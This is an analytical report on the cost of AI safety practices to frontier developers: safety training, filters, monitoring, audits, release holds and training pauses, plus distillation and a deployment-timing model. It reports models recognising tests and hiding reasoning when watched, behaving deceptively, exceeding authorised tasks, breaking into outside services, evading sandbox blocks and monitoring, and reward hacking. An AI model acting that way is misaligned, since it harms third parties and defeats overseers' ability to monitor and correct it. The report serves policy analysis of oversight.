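When the dot product of the reasoning and safety gradients is negative, the method removes the part of the safety gradient that opposes reasoning. Suppose the reasoning gradient is (1, 0) and the safety gradient is (−0.6, 0.8). The corrected safety gradient is (0, 0.8), which no longer harms reasoning but is 20% shorter, so the model learns safety more slowly.

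Sun and colleagues report no loss of general reasoning in models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion weights. Their claim to have eliminated the tax is a little strong, because the guarantee is only approximate and small losses could build up over many steps. Avoiding the performance loss also takes extra compute, because the method needs several sampled answers per prompt and another model to grade them. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that earlier methods reduced the tax but left a slight loss.

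The 15-point figure is a poor guide to how much performance frontier developers lose to safety training. It was measured on open models from early 2025 that received safety training as the last step, and better methods have since appeared. But frontier developers have not published comparable before-and-after measurements for their own models, and a loss of even a point or two would matter in a close race.

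### Interpretability, risk reports and audits

Interpretability research studies a model's internal workings to find out why it behaves as it does. Its costs are mainly salaries and experiments. A team of 50 at $1 million each would cost $50 million a year. If those 50 people would otherwise have done capability research in a lab of 500, the lab's work on algorithms would fall about a week and a half behind over a year, according to the earlier calculation for reassigned researchers. The research can also save money, since the linear probes in Anthropic's newer filter depend on reading a model's activations.

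A risk report describes the dangers a company sees in its models and what it has done about them. Writing one takes perhaps a few million dollars' worth of staff time, and it delays other work only if that work has to wait for the report, as some would under Amodei's proposal. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to require a risk assessment whenever a developer starts work on a new model or tries to deploy one internally. OpenAI already writes a safety case, a structured argument that the work is safe enough, before reinforcement learning runs that it expects to make a model much more capable.

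Reports can also help competitors. OpenAI published the perplexity of its models over time "despite its competitive sensitivity". A disclosure that helps rivals catch up reduces a developer's lead without delaying the developer, and none of the four kinds of cost includes this effect.

In an outside audit, independent reviewers check the company's practices. Amodei suggests that they should also try to steal the model weights in simulated cyberattacks. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. A yearly audit need not delay any particular model, but a company that releases a model every two months would release about six between audits. Most of the cost would come from fixing the problems the auditors find. The fees are probably small for a large developer, since Alexander estimated that a whole year of dangerous-capability testing would cost only $25 million.

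### The costs side by side

In the table, "measured" means researchers published a test result, "reported" means a company gave a figure without the underlying data, and "judgement" means the entry is an estimate or inference.

| Practice | Delay cost | Fixed cost | Running cost | Performance cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting weights | Over a month for one pre-training run (reported) | Tens of millions of dollars or more (judgement) | Security staff, slower research (judgement) | None for customers (judgement) |
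| Misuse filters | None if ready before release (judgement) | Engineering and attack testing (judgement) | 23.7% more compute in 2025 (measured), about 0.8% for the successor (judgement) | 0.38 points more refusals in 2025, 0.05% of queries refused by the successor (measured) |
| Monitoring | Small unless it takes research compute (judgement) | Building the monitors (judgement) | About 20% more compute at OpenAI (reported) | A slight loss for readable reasoning (measured), more if a developer rejects better designs (judgement) |
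| Safety training | Small if planned into the schedule (judgement) | Data and compute for each model (judgement) | None (judgement) | About 15 points on two open models, none with a newer method (measured) |
| Interpretability | A week or two a year if it takes researchers from capability work (judgement) | Tens of millions of dollars a year (judgement) | Almost none for probes (measured) | None (judgement) |
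| Risk reports | None unless a run has to wait (judgement) | A few million dollars each (judgement) | None (judgement) | None (judgement) |
| Outside audits | None on a yearly schedule (judgement) | Up to about $25 million a year (judgement) | None (judgement) | None (judgement) |

Measurements mostly cover running costs and performance losses, which researchers can test by running a model with and without the safeguard. A fixed cost appears only in a company's accounts, and measuring a delay would require knowing the schedule the company would otherwise have followed.

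### Do developers adopt these practices more readily than delays?

If time is harder to give up than money, we would expect developers to have adopted these practices before long delays. The order of events fits this prediction. Anthropic announced its security programme and tested its first filters in 2025, and OpenAI published its monitoring tests that December, while Anthropic's postponement of pre-training came only in late 2026. But models also became much more dangerous in between, so the companies had less reason to pause in 2025, which could also explain the order.

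Developers also resist costs other than delay. Anthropic, for example, worked to reduce the 23.7% overhead of its first filter. A practice's benefits to the developer may also matter as much as the type of cost it imposes.

Security is the clearest example of a safety measure that also serves a developer's commercial interests. Mathur reports that Anthropic plans to move more research into secure environments to protect its algorithmic secrets. A company with no interest in safety would want much of the same protection, so only the spending beyond that is a safety cost. Anthropic also gave security as one of its main reasons for postponing pre-training, which suggests that a developer will accept even a delay for something it values commercially.

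Customers may want some of these practices too. Amodei writes that customers and the media, like recruits, sometimes reward responsible conduct. This is plausible for security, which protects customers' own data, but less so for filters, which many security specialists dislike. Filters have a different commercial benefit: a company may be unable to sell its most capable models without them. Anthropic lost sales when Fable was off the market for two and a half weeks, and a better filter might have kept it on sale. A developer that pays for a filter for this reason is spending money to save time, as the claim predicts.

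Developers probably don't choose these practices because they are easier to announce. Amodei's six-week postponement was at least as easy to announce as 18,000 repairs, and it made the headlines. A more serious suspicion is that developers want to price out smaller rivals. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) quotes the former White House adviser David Sacks accusing Anthropic of regulatory capture, the use of regulation to keep out competitors. It also reports the economist Alex Tabarrok's reply that real capture happens slowly and mostly in private, unlike the public debate about AI. Sacks's accusation concerns the laws Anthropic wants, and it cannot explain why a company would spend money on safeguards that no law requires of anyone.

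Readable reasoning would be a better test, because it has less commercial value than security or filters and preserving it mainly lowers performance. In a race for capability, lower performance is hard to distinguish from a delay. For example, a design decision that lowered a model's score on Epoch's index by two points would set its developer back by about seven weeks. If the report about Astra's looped architecture is right, OpenAI accepted a type of design that its own research links to less visible reasoning. One unconfirmed case proves little, but it fits the idea that developers give up money more easily than time or capability.

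## Safety practices paid for mainly in time

Testing a finished model, delaying its release and stopping work after a warning all inherently take time. A developer can hire more engineers to finish a filter sooner, but spending more won't shorten a two-week halt. If developers care most about avoiding delay, they will probably cut these practices short when competition increases and be reluctant to promise them in advance.

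### From six months of testing to less than a week

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing time from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The newspaper's sources were eight people who worked for OpenAI or for outside testers. Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025) says they had "just days" for evaluations that normally took several months. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that some testers got less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and that one called the change "reckless".

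When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated Preparedness Framework, which contains its rules for testing and safeguarding models with dangerous abilities. The rules alone do not show whether testers had enough time to apply them.

Competition is a plausible reason for the cut in testing time. Six months of testing was about half as long as the year GPT-4 spent at the top of Epoch's index. First place now changes hands about every seven weeks, so a model delayed by six months would probably rank behind three or four newer ones at release. But OpenAI might have needed less time because it could reuse earlier tests, or because each new model differed less from the last. Eight anonymous accounts are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Less than a week is too short for even one ten-day agent trial.

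OpenAI's treatment of its Astra model in 2026 suggests a longer window for testing. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber abilities in Astra, the highest level in its framework. After more evaluations, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September that the model had reached that level. The 25 days between the two announcements were longer than the testing periods described by testers in 2025, but much shorter than GPT-4's six months. OpenAI spent part of that time building safeguards, and outside testers may have had less time than the company's own staff.

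More time would not necessarily have settled whether Astra was safe. Rodriguez (2026), in a podcast episode for the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, reports that the model could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. According to Rodriguez, the testers told OpenAI that they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway. She is arguing for binding rules, and OpenAI judged that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. Still, if a model behaves well because it recognises a test, another month of similar tests would reveal little, so a delay is worthwhile only if testers have something useful to do with the time.

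### Holding back part of a model, or all of it

A staged release delays a model only for some customers or uses. OpenAI planned to give access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities first to a small group of testers, and then to more security specialists through the Daybreak Blue programme. Other customers would get the model without those abilities.

Withholding only some of a model's capabilities can make a delay much cheaper. If advanced cyber work would bring in 5% of the model's revenue, withholding it for 30 days costs as much as withholding the whole model for a day and a half. Like other holds at release, a staged release need not slow research.

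But customers who get the model early may get a less useful one, so OpenAI in effect replaced part of the delay with reduced usefulness. It expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended, and warned that they might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to obtain forbidden cyber help through jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

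OpenAI was due to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October 2026. On 28 September, the company said it had shelved the launch because the model did not meet its safety and alignment standards. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond the tasks users had authorised.

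The fault was partly a side effect of making the model more useful. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* explains that OpenAI had reduced "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets difficult. A more persistent model is also more likely to carry on without permission. OpenAI could presumably have launched a less persistent model on time, so it had a choice between a delay and lower performance.

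While it held back GPT-6.1, OpenAI still had another new model to sell, the original GPT-6 Astra, just as Anthropic had during its own release hold. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the bar was particularly high for models released to users, so the decision may not have stopped OpenAI's researchers from using GPT-6.1 internally. OpenAI's rivals did not wait, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

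### OpenAI's pause in August

OpenAI's first long stoppage of the summer came after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed on 18 August that the company had immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way to execute code, then decided workload by workload what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at the time of the disclosure and restarted on 28 August. OpenAI has not published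 when that run would otherwise have begun, so the delay could be ten days or more, or less if the run was not yet ready.

Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, and OpenAI used them to check its safeguards. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also shifted resources towards safety. The disruption lasted longer than "two weeks" suggests. On 18 August many Astra workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and safety and alignment work had priority. Forkast quotes Mia Glaese, who leads safety and alignment at OpenAI: "We are very far from everything running back to normal." At the start of September the company was still holding back some small experimental runs.

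Part of this delay came from a capability threshold that OpenAI had set in advance, not from the break-in. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), once OpenAI could not rule out critical cyber abilities in Astra, its framework required it to slow the model's development until it had suitable safeguards. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face incident. Nobody can say how much time the threshold added, because OpenAI was repairing its systems during the same weeks anyway.

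PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's pause with Meta's acceleration. Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios's *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (19 August 2026).

### Anthropic's riskier training environments

Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had been pausing work too. Its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents that it reported on 30 July, and the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate case on 4 August. In response, Anthropic stopped outside organisations from running cyber evaluations on its unreleased models and briefly stopped running its own. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. All of this happened within about a month, so the pause had probably already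 begun when Anthropic explained why it did not need one like OpenAI's.

Anthropic used the time to build a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape its environment, blocks the attempt and alerts a person. By 31 August most reinforcement learning had resumed, though some environments were still waiting for a manual review and others for an improved classifier. Training in the lower-risk environments had continued throughout, so the pause of several weeks in some of the work does not measure the company's overall delay.

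OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, gained little from the interruption because it was holding back Astra at the time. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that both companies were slowing some releases and pausing some training, but neither was stopping.

### Eleven days in September

On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got around a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later, Mint reports. Under the procedure OpenAI had described in August, staff had 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm on the most serious alerts before they were expected to pause the activity. If this was one of those alerts, staff exceeded the limit by about two hours.

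OpenAI then stopped all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. This pause was broader than the one in August, when smaller runs continued. Teams of AI agents tried to break out of the company's restricted environments and found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own configuration. Reinforcement learning and internal use resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

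OpenAI decided for itself when its defences were good enough. In late October the evaluators METR and Redwood Research published a pilot review from earlier in the year that had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the repairs.

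### How expensive were these stoppages?

OpenAI wrote in August of "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it has not given a figure for either pause, in dollars or in weeks of lost progress. The earlier model of a level race for a $100 billion prize gives a rough upper limit on the cost if each day of a pause delays the developer's finish by a day.

| Stoppage at OpenAI | Length | Cost if every day counts |
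|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | 14 days | $6.1 billion |
| From the first Astra warning to the judgement that its safeguards sufficed | 25 days | $10.8 billion |
| Most capable models in September | 11 days | $4.8 billion |

The two August figures can't be added together because the work overlapped. The true costs are probably lower. Under the earlier calculation for a pause in all training, a developer that halts for 11 days is about five days behind after three months and two days behind after six. A two-day delay would cost only about $0.9 billion.

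That calculation assumes that research continues during the pause, but in September OpenAI also stopped the tool use that its best research agents depend on. Rodriguez argues that if a rival's AI systems could do all of its research, a month's pause might put the pausing company several months behind. No developer had reached that stage by the September pause, but agents were already doing enough of OpenAI's work that their absence mattered.

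Figures for lost market share would be even harder to interpret. OpenAI launched Astra soon after its August pause, so its sales could have risen even if the pause had hurt the company. A halt in training also affects customers only when the next model is late, and by then prices and rivals' products will have changed. One would need to know when that model would otherwise have appeared, and how good it would have been, to attribute lost customers to the pause.

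### What the companies have promised

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out what the company will do as its models become more dangerous. In earlier versions, Anthropic promised to pause if it did not have adequate safeguards, but it dropped that promise in version 3.0, from February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

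Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might if other developers did not make similar commitments. But many people had taken the policy as a commitment to stop alone if necessary.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework has a different exception, which lets the company adjust its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Rodriguez paraphrases this more bluntly as "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well," though the clause permits an adjustment without requiring one.

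| | Anthropic, February 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What the company may relax | A pause | Its safeguard requirements |
| When | It has no significant lead | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Cost it could avoid | Delay | Delay, money or performance |

The Anthropic change is better evidence than OpenAI's clause that developers resist delay in particular. Anthropic removed a promise that would have delayed it, and the new version relies more on published safety roadmaps, risk reports and outside review, which mainly require money and staff. OpenAI's clause is less specific to delay, since it could let the company run a cheaper filter or refuse fewer requests just as easily as launch sooner.

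Both companies say competition makes them reluctant to act alone. OpenAI says it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). A frontier laboratory's report, as summarised by Fudan University, argues more strongly that a company that pauses while its competitors advance falls behind without making the world much safer. This argument is convenient for a company that would rather not pause, but it also has some merit. If a rival with weaker safeguards builds the dangerous system a month later, the pause has delayed that system by only a month.

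Anthropic also had a reason unrelated to competitors. The staff member who led the rewrite thought some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. A rule can make staff spend months proving they have met a particular standard when other work would reduce the risk more.

### Short pauses and open-ended ones

Developers sometimes accepted delays alone in 2026. OpenAI slowed Astra because of its own evaluations and withheld GPT-6.1 without waiting for anyone else to hold back a model. Anthropic kept Mythos from general release for about four months, starting the same month it dropped its promise to pause. In August, OpenAI could in principle have looked for a way to use its exception, but it slowed down instead.

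The companies seem to avoid committing to delays of unknown length. A promise to pause until safeguards are adequate has no upper limit. Suppose such a pause has a 90% chance of lasting two weeks and a 10% chance of lasting six months. In the level race above, two weeks cost $6.1 billion and six months cost nearly $48 billion, so the promise has an expected cost of about $10 billion, almost half of it from the unlikely long pause. A company that hasn't made the promise can accept a two-week pause when one arises and refuse a six-month one.

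This freedom also makes voluntary pauses unreliable. A company would need to pause longest when a problem is hard to solve, which is when it has most reason to change its mind. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports. A few weeks of strengthening sandboxes and improving monitoring would not solve a problem of that kind. OpenAI is also revising its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so the rule that slowed Astra may not apply in the same form to its successors.

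### Delay caused by too little safety work

Several of these pauses happened because earlier precautions had failed. A developer that skips safety work to save time may therefore lose more time later, which complicates the claim that safety slows developers down.

OpenAI saw signs of trouble weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Earlier in the year, it had paused an internal model that kept evading security controls, as *OpenAI pauses advanced AI model after repeated security evasions* recounts. But its monitoring still did not cover every training run and evaluation in which models could use tools. OpenAI extended the monitoring only after the incident, when doing so also required a pause.

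Anthropic found a similar gap. Its spring security drive had focused on training and its staff's use of agents, and had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations. The July incidents happened in a third-party environment where somebody had mistakenly left internet access open. Anthropic now asks evaluators to check the configuration before every evaluation and to first have the model look for ways out of the environment. That takes some time, but probably much less than the weeks of interrupted work that followed the incidents.

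An experiment at Anthropic gives some support to the idea that early delays can prevent later ones. During its month-long freeze in April, the company flagged more than a tenth of its production training environments for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks. To test the effect of such environments, researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 that were open to cheating. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. Because the test model was trained on a concentrated set of bad environments, the experiment does not show how many incidents the freeze prevented. Anthropic only suspects that its quality control prevented something worse.

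Whether a precaution saves time depends on how much it lowers the risk of a later pause. Suppose a two-day check reduces the chance of a two-week pause from 30% to 10%. The check prevents 0.2 × 14 = 2.8 days of delay on average, which is more than the two days it takes, so a developer that cares only about speed should do it. If the chance falls only from 30% to 20%, the check prevents 1.4 days of delay on average and slows the developer down overall.

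A company that hates delay should be eager to do the first kind of check, and even more eager to spend money on safeguards that take no time. OpenAI and Anthropic missed some of these, which suggests that they underestimated the risk, or that nobody had time to look while rivals were so close. Incidents also hurt different parties than missed deadlines do. Some of the harm from July's break-in fell on Hugging Face and the other services, so even a developer that had estimated the risk correctly might have done fewer checks than would have been best for everyone.

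## When a developer that waits loses little ground

The earlier race model assumed that a rival keeps its own pace while a developer waits, so each week of effective delay shortens the lead by a week. The loss may be smaller if the rival copies the developer's models, because the rival has fewer new models to copy during the delay. It may also be smaller if the developer lets a rival deploy first and learns from the rival's mistakes.

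### How much Chinese developers gain by following

In distillation, a developer trains its own model to imitate a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that one small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on 800,000 examples from the company's best model. Companies often distil their own models, but American developers object when Chinese developers distil American models without permission. Anthropic found that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

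In December 2026, ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese developers, who were six to seven months behind US developers, would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from US models. It concluded that the US could slow down alone with less risk to its lead than many people think.

The top US labs have roughly 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, calculated from the past relationship between compute and capability that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. It then estimated from scarce evidence, including DeepSeek's distillation experiments, that distillation lets the Chinese labs make up about 6.5 of those months. That leaves a lead of about 6.5 months, close to the average gap of seven months that Epoch AI measures.

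A 16-fold compute advantage is four doublings, so each doubling is worth 3.25 months. Distillation is worth two doublings, so 80,000 Hours compares it to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) offers a similar guess, that distillation can reduce the compute needed several-fold but probably cannot make up for a tenfold shortage.

The match with the measured gap is weaker support than it looks, because talent and data also affect the gap and errors in the two estimates could cancel out. If ChinaTalk's two months for unreleased models are added, the gap is nine months, and copying makes up only four months of the 13-month gap that compute alone would produce.

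### What a follower can copy

ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", from cycling, where a rider close behind the leader meets less wind. The term covers more than distillation. Followers can adopt methods that the leaders have proved, and buy the same training data and reinforcement learning environments months later at a much lower price. They can also read research posts, hear gossip, or steal secrets and model weights. ChinaTalk suspects that these advantages together are worth somewhat more than 6.5 months.

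Just knowing that something works can help a follower decide where to put its effort. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Several companies likewise built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1.

A company that holds back a finished model denies rivals the model's outputs and the proof that its methods work. But data vendors can still sell the environments used to train it, staff can still talk, and spies can still steal the unreleased weights. A release delay therefore removes only part of what followers gain from the leader.

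### Holding back releases or stopping development

Suppose a leader is seven months ahead of its rival and releases every model as soon as it is ready. The leader then either starts holding each model back for three months or stops development for three months. The rival is either a copier, which always matches what the leader had released seven months earlier, or independent, advancing at its own steady pace. The table gives the leader's advantage in months of progress, counted from when the delay starts.

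| Leader's choice | Rival | Internal lead after 3 months | Internal lead after 10 months | Released lead after 3 months | Released lead after 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back releases | Copier | 7 | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| Hold back releases | Independent | 7 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Stop development | Copier | 4 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Stop development | Independent | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The copier gains ground at first because it is still learning from models that the leader released before the delay. The gap widens again when the copier reaches the three months in which the leader released nothing new. An independent rival, by contrast, keeps whatever it gains. If the leader only held back releases, its internal lead grows to ten months, because it kept improving its models while the copier learned from older ones.

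In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment recalls that in 2023 Chinese companies delayed releasing models for three to six months while regulators wrote rules for generative AI. He says this "genuinely slowed things down". American companies did not rely on Chinese models, so the delay did not slow them.

Chinese developers partly copy and partly make progress on their own. If they would be 13.5 months behind without copying, then in this example holding models back from release for 6.5 months already leaves them nothing useful to copy. A longer hold only shrinks the leader's advantage in released models. With a nine-month hold, the internal lead would still be 13.5 months, but the lead in released models would be only 4.5 months.

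We also can't infer from the seven-month figure how soon a follower could overtake a leader that stopped. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level from how long the follower will need to reach the leader's. Researchers normally measure the first, because the second requires a forecast. If the leader stopped, an independent rival seven months behind would pull ahead after seven months. A copier could reach the leader's last model in the same time but would then have to make its own advances. Since it would have needed 13.5 months to reach that model without copying, it might take several months longer to pull clearly ahead.

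### Limits on compute

ChinaTalk expects limits on compute, or on the use of AI to automate research, to erase a chunk of the US lead but probably not all of it. At 3.25 months per doubling, halving American compute would cut the lead that compute alone produces from 13 months to 9.75. The actual lead would fall from 6.5 months to about 4.9 if copying still recovered half of the compute lead, or to 3.25 if copying still recovered 6.5 months. The Institute for Progress's estimate fits both assumptions equally well, so it is uncertain how much such a limit would shrink the lead, even if the estimate is right.

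The US can offset some of this loss by restricting its rivals' compute. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) describes a rule, in force since 19 November, that requires some overseas data centres to get permission before providing large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. If the rule halved Chinese compute while the US halved its own, the ratio would stay at 16.

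### Would Chinese developers slow down much?

Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that followers do not depend much on distillation, which means training on a stronger model's outputs. Those outputs mostly give a new model a start in reasoning. The big gains come later, from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which does not use other models' outputs. DeepSeek's original R1 paper described a model that learned to reason this way without that start, though less efficiently. Beren also expects that Chinese companies could pay human experts to write training data, as American ones do. He knows distillation first-hand because he works at Zyphra, an AI company that also uses it. Epoch AI agrees that followers have to do their own reinforcement learning, but still expects distillation to help them considerably.

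Some Chinese developers depend on distillation much more than others. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, which draws on visits to most of the leading labs, explains that independent companies such as Moonshot and MiniMax use it because they lack good data, while labs inside Alibaba or ByteDance can get data from the parent company's other businesses. According to the article, delayed American releases would therefore be only a temporary setback, but it doesn't estimate how long this would last. ByteDance's founder has banned its AI lab from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he believes distillation can at best close the gap and makes it hard to surpass the leader.

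Zhipu missed the planned launch of its GLM-5.5 model in November 2026, and two sources in HeadTopics' *US Chip Curbs and Distillation Crackdown Slow Chinese AI Models* partly blamed American safeguards against distillation. But the new rule on overseas data centres took effect at the same time. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations told Reuters that the company's major releases could go from about six months apart to more than a year apart if it lost all its overseas compute. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives an estimate that Chinese models' lag could grow from 3–6 months to about nine months. This evidence suggests that Chinese developers depend on American technology, but it cannot separate the effect of copying from that of chips.

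The safeguards also complicate the case for release delays. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the amount of data that distillers collect by 90–99%, at a possible cost of 5–7% of its revenue. If the measures keep working, followers can copy little even from released models, so delaying a release would deny them little more. But Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the measures. ChinaTalk points out that a coding model's actions stay visible even when its reasoning is hidden, and that a follower can check the copied code by running tests. Release delays would therefore hurt followers most where the safeguards fail.

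### Rivals only a few weeks apart

The argument is much weaker between American companies. Epoch AI notes that even a company that immediately knew how to reproduce a rival's methods would need perhaps three months for a new training run. A competitor six weeks behind would catch up through its own work before it finished copying. It also has comparable compute, so it has less need to copy. If the leader stops for six weeks, the competitor probably resembles the independent rival in the table and catches up.

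Companies also copy each other. American researchers change employers, hear about each other's methods and read the same papers, so a company that waits may learn something from its competitors. This slightly reduces how far it falls behind, but it still needs time to use what it learns.

A Chinese follower also loses little if only one American company holds back a model, since it can copy the others. While Anthropic kept Mythos from general release, for example, Chinese developers could still learn from OpenAI's models. ChinaTalk's argument therefore applies far better to a delay by the whole American industry than to a delay by a single company.

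### Lost customers and lasting losses

A company that holds back a model loses sales even if its research continues. On 13 June 2026, the day after the US banned foreigners from using Fable, Zhipu announced GLM-5.2 at less than a tenth of Fable's price. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* suggested that the ban might give users reasons to consider alternatives to American AI.

ChinaTalk argues that the lost revenue would not necessarily go to Chinese companies. Data from OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers use hundreds of models, give this some support. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that seven of the ten most used models there in August 2026 were Chinese open models, but closed providers took 96% of model revenue between May and September 2025. The figures are almost a year apart, so the revenue share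 may have changed. Many customers would probably move to another American company, so the company that waited would still lose them.

Losing revenue can eventually slow research too, because revenue pays for chips. Meanwhile, the company can use the withheld model for research, and Epoch AI expects that running the best models internally may widen the gap between rich and poor developers. So a release delay does not slow the growth of capabilities, as ChinaTalk accepts. It gives testers and the public more time before wide use, but does nothing about models that cause harm inside the company or during evaluation, as OpenAI's did in July.

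A lead may also never recover. In the table it recovers only against a copier, and that takes ten months. If AI systems were accelerating research by then, even a copier might start improving its models on its own while the gap was only four months. Customers who have moved their data and working habits to another product may not come back.

### Waiting for a rival to find the danger

A developer can also gain from waiting if a rival's launch reveals a danger that both systems share. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each deploy an AI system now or wait one period. Each system is unsafe with probability λ. If a firm deploys a safe system, it earns a profit in both periods. An unsafe system causes a disaster, costs the firm L, and leaves the market.

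A firm that waits tests its system privately. The test detects an unsafe system with probability β and never gives a false alarm. The firm also sees how its rival fared, which is informative about its own system if the two carry similar risks. The correlation ρ measures that similarity, from 0 for unrelated risks to 1 for identical ones. But a rival that has already deployed a safe system keeps a share k of the market, where k is more than half, so waiting can leave the firm with the smaller share.

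Suppose a firm alone in the market earns $10 billion a period, a disaster costs it $90 billion, k is 70%, and both periods count equally. A firm that deploys for a single period then loses money on average if λ exceeds 10%.

Suppose first that the test is perfect. The firms' combined profit is highest if both wait, since they can learn everything without risking a disaster. But each gains by going first if both systems turn out to be safe, and that gain is worth

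$10 billion × (k − ½) × (1 − λ)(1 − λ + ρλ)

If this gain exceeds the expected loss from deploying now, both firms deploy early. If the gain is between half the loss and the whole loss, each firm deploys only if it expects the other to, because they would then split the market and the loss. Choi and colleagues attribute this outcome to the fear of missing out. If the gain is less than half the loss, both wait. The next table uses a correlation of 0.5.

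| Chance that a system is unsafe | Expected loss from deploying now | Gain from going first | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | $1.0 billion | $1.7 billion | Both deploy too early |
| 12% | $2.0 billion | $1.7 billion | Both deploy early if each expects the other to |
| 15% | $5.0 billion | $1.6 billion | Both wait |

Firms may wait too long if their tests are poor and their systems are very similar. Suppose two firms' systems carry identical risks and have a 15.5% chance of being unsafe, and the test detects 75% of unsafe systems. If one firm deploys and the other waits, the one that deploys expects to earn $0.4 billion. The one that waits expects $2.5 billion, because it enters only after seeing that the first firm's system is safe. If both wait, each expects $1.2 billion. Neither wants to go first, even though together they would expect $2.95 billion if one launched early and $2.35 billion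 if both waited.

With identical risks and these payoffs, the precision of the test determines which mistake the firms make. If the test detects 75% of unsafe systems, they wait too long when λ is between 14.6% and 16.5%. If it detects 95%, they deploy too early when λ is between 11.0% and 12.3%, and may also do so when λ is between 12.3% and 13.5%. A larger advantage for the first firm makes early deployment more likely.

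"Too long" here means only too long for the firms' profits. When a disaster would harm society far more than it costs the firms, Choi and colleagues find that society does best if both firms wait, unless the second period matters much more than the first. In that case, a firm that waits for its rival to take the risk may be doing what a regulator would want.

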